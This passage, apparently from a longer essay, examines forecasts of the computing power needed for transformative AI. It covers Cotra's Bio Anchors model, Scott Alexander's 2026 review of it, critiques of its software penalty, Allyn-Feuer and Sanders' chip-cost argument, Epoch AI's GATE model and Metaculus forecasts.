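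Cotra used the brain as an anchor for the size of the model, but allowed for larger or smaller models. She also looked for a practical minimum, the least training compute that would be enough "given 2020 architectures and algorithms", and she expected it to fall. She was more confident about upper limits than lower ones. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work, and a 90% chance that the evolution hypothesis or one requiring less compute would.

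Cotra based the firmest lower limit in her forecast on what companies had not yet built. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million to train. Cotra reasoned that if that much were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, or at least models with a massive economic effect. She therefore set the probability of anything below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis. The argument is sensible, but the limit applies only to the methods of 2020.

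Her median date for when someone could afford the training was around 2050.

### What Alexander's review found

By February 2026, that date looked too late to most people who follow the subject. Scott Alexander examined why in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He assessed Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model using figures that John Crox had compiled in 2025, mostly from Epoch AI.

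The crucial quantity is effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently people can use it. If companies double their computing and triple the efficiency of their methods, effective compute grows sixfold. Cotra's assumptions implied growth of 3.6-fold a year, while the Epoch AI data showed 10.7-fold. Over ten years, the first rate compounds to about 370,000-fold and the second to about 20 billion-fold.

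Most of the difference came from algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed methods would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Crox put the figure at about three times. Cotra was fairly close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but she left out the trend towards longer training runs.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it directly. Alexander thinks the study was a poor guide because progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." The blogger Nostalgebraist had also noticed this and complained that a complicated model might depend on one or two inputs its author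 had barely studied.

When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, the date for general AI moved to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the anchors themselves were reasonable. He adds that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the current median. He also quotes a critic, Marius Hobbhahn, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important, uncertain inputs.

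This diagnosis is uncertain. Transformative AI has not arrived, so Alexander is comparing the forecast with current expectations, which could also be wrong. The 10.7-fold rate is uncertain too, because it includes an estimate of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI has since put at anywhere from twofold to 50-fold a year.

That uncertainty makes it hard to say which of Cotra's hypotheses today's models have reached. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, a training run of 10^26 FLOP now equals about 7×10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods, still far below her lowest median for neural networks, 10^31. At Epoch AI's later best guess of tenfold a year, the same run equals 10^32 FLOP, which is above that median. Her anchors could therefore be roughly right or already too high, depending on how fast methods have improved, which nobody has measured well.

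Critics of the review think it is not critical enough of the anchors. A chain of rough guesses can give a good answer when each guess is wrong by about a factor of two, because some of the errors cancel. Averaging several anchors also helps if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not if the anchors have no real connection with how people build AI. These critics see the nematode calculation as a warning that Cotra's may have none. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. This shows that the odd anchors did little harm, but the remaining one could still be unsound.

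They also disagree about whether AI progress has been as smooth as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky, who thinks the compute required depends on what people know, had predicted that unforeseen methods would make her calculation irrelevant. His defenders point to reasoning models, which gain ability without a larger training run. Alexander accepts that these models changed the trend in 2024 but thinks the effect was too small to matter much in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. Longer reasoning also adds to the cost of every task, and beyond some point it costs more than hiring a person.

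### Kidneys, leaves and the software penalty

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander shared a different weakness that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, had found in the penalty for software that is worse than the brain. Schneider-Joseph quotes Cotra as judging AI about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse, give or take one, but the part of her report that sets the training requirement uses only one order of magnitude. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with human kidneys and solar panels with leaves, as well as the number of operations a graphics chip performs per watt.

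Most of these comparisons have little to do with the AI software of 2020. As Schneider-Joseph points out, they would have given a very similar penalty 20 years earlier or 20 years later, although the software changed enormously in that time. They might indicate how well engineers usually do against evolution, but they can't show how far a particular year's networks are from the brain. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

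If Cotra's estimate of running compute is ten times too high, so is her estimate of the number of parameters, because she derived one from the other. Under her formula, the training requirement is then too high by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 60. At her assumed growth of 3.6-fold a year, that delays the forecast by about three years. A wholly unjustified penalty of 2.5 orders of magnitude would delay it by about eight.

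By the same calculation, Cotra's brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would have to be more than a million times too high to make the forecast 20 years too late on its own. The brain would then perform fewer than 10^9 operations per second, Moravec's estimate for the retina alone. An error in the brain figure therefore cannot explain most of a 20-year error in the forecast, but an error in the growth rate easily can.

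Overestimating the compute needed could still explain some of the error in Cotra's forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about a hundredth of the parameters she expected, and at 100 tokens a second it uses about 1/500 of the running compute. If general AI turns out to need only a hundredth of her 10^16 FLOP/s, the overestimate would account for six or seven years of the error. Some of that would overlap with her error about algorithmic progress, because better methods are one reason models can be small.

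### A million chips per worker

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from a much higher brain figure and reached a far more sceptical forecast. They assumed that an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does 10^15 useful FLOP/s and would cost $2.50 an hour at large scale. Matching a brain that runs at 10^20 FLOP/s would then take 100,000 chips and cost $250,000 an hour. At 10^21 FLOP/s, it would take a million chips and cost $2.5 million an hour. The cost would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 to reach their threshold of $25 an hour.

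The forecasters didn't expect chips to improve that much. They gave a 98% chance that computing would become at least ten times cheaper by 2043, but only a 48% chance that it would become 100 times cheaper. Chipmakers themselves were predicting slower progress. Electricity is another obstacle, since a million H100s use about $100,000 of it an hour. Running 100 million AIs, each on a million H100s, would take about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

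The rest of the saving therefore had to come from AI that needs less computing than a brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% chance that the requirement would be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's computing, in either direction, and a 20% chance that it would be outside that range. Combining this with their forecast for chips, they estimated a 16% chance that transformative AGI would cost less than $25 an hour to run by 2043.

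Nearly 15 of those 16 percentage points come from cases in which the AI needs less than a thousandth of the brain's computing. The paper itself states with at least 99% confidence that if AI as cheap as human labour exists by 2043, it will be because it needs far less compute than the brain. If the paper had treated the brain's computing as a minimum instead of a reference point, none of the combinations in its table would have cost less than $25 an hour, and the chance would have been about zero instead of 16%.

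The choice of brain figure makes a large difference to this step. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain's worth of computing cost $2.50 an hour in 2023, a tenth of the threshold. If we centre the same spread on his figure and keep the chip forecast unchanged, the chance of meeting the threshold rises from 16% to about 66%. But the overall forecast depends on nine other steps, including a 40% chance of finding a way for AI to learn faster than people and a 60% chance of cheap, capable robots. Changing the brain figure in this step alone therefore raises the overall probability from 0.4% to less than 2%. A lower brain figure would also make it easier to produce enough chips, a step given a 46% chance in the forecast.

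The price of AI work in 2026 doesn't fit their brain figure well. Anthropic's agents for alignment research cost about $22 an hour, slightly less than the threshold. At 2023 chip prices, that buys about 9×10^15 FLOP/s, and even if chips had become 100 times cheaper since then, it would buy less than 10^18. The agents therefore do skilled research work on far less computing than 10^20 FLOP/s, though they are not transformative AGI, which would also have to do physical work.

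Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought that Cotra's lifetime hypothesis, which requires the least compute of her hypotheses, was probably right about how much experience an AI needs. With their brain figure, 30 years of learning takes about 10^30 FLOP and costs roughly $700 billion. That is 10,000 times the upper limit for most of the Claude models of 2026. This suggests that they should have given more weight to lower requirements, though it doesn't refute a forecast about 2043.

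### A floor inside an economic model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) comes closer to using the brain as an actual minimum. GATE is a computer model of how AI could change the economy as it takes over more tasks. It ranks all tasks from the easiest, i = 0, to the hardest, i = 1, and gives each a minimum running compute for replacing one worker:

minimum running compute = 10^(15 + 9i) FLOP per year

The low end comes from reading printed characters, an early success of automation. Reading one character took roughly a million FLOP, so a machine that reads 20 a second for a year performs about 6×10^14 FLOP, which the modellers rounded up to 10^15. The high end comes from Carlsmith's figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3×10^22 FLOP per year. The modellers raised this to 10^24 on the grounds that the brain "is known to be highly efficient". The hardest tasks therefore need at least 3×10^16 FLOP/s,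 with an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude either way.

*GATE*'s default requirement is doubtful as a minimum, because it is about 30 times the amount of computing that Carlsmith judged probably sufficient. The brain's efficiency may explain why engineers' first attempts would need more computing than the brain does, but not why every later attempt would.

The formula also implies that most tasks need relatively little computing power. A task halfway up the ranking needs only about 10^12 FLOP/s, a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain, and only about the hardest sixth of tasks need more than Carlsmith's 10^15. The modellers had evidence for the two ends of the scale and got these proportions by assuming that the requirement rises by a constant factor from each task to the next.

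The minimum in *GATE*'s equations is also a practical floor that falls as software improves, because *GATE* measures it in effective compute, relative to the software of 2025. When software becomes ten times as efficient, the same task needs a tenth of the real operations. By default, the model allows software to improve about 10,000-fold. The hardest tasks could then run on 3×10^12 real FLOP/s, which is below every brain estimate in the table of neuroscience figures.

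*GATE* takes its central estimate of the training compute needed to automate every task, 10^36.5 FLOP, from Cotra. Her figures describe the methods of 2020, while *GATE* counts from the software of 2025, and the modellers mention no adjustment for the five years between. At threefold progress a year, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of about 240 in that time. A forecast can reuse a brain estimate from an earlier one, so when the two agree, the second may not be independent evidence.

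### What forecasters expect the figure to be

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have predicted the required computing power directly. In *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, Aguirre (2019) asked how much would be needed to replicate human intelligence at about human speed. The question can be settled only if, by 2075, someone emulates a whole brain or builds an AI that passes a strong test of human-level ability. Someone must also publish an estimate of the computing power that is accurate to within a factor of five.

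In early 2023 the median forecast was 3×10^17 FLOP/s, the figure Byrnes discussed. The median on Anthony Aguirre's question was 1.6×10^17 in September 2024. By autumn 2025 it had fallen to 9.9×10^16, according to Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019), which is the same question under a longer title. The median fell by only a factor of three in almost three years, although AI systems improved enormously over that time.

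That change is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In September 2024 the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 6.8×10^14 to 4.3×10^19 FLOP/s, nearly five orders of magnitude. A quarter of the probability was below 6.8×10^14, which is less than Carlsmith's central figure, and about 7% was below 10^12, a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain. Few of the forecasters can have considered the brain's computation a strict minimum, unless they also accepted a very low estimate of it.

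The slow decline does not show that the required amount has stayed high. Only 19 people joined the question after Byrnes counted 108 forecasters, bringing the total to 127 by autumn 2025, and earlier forecasters may not have returned to update their answers. Even if a forecast of 10^17 were correct, that would be the amount the builders of one system used, and 10^14 might still have been enough.
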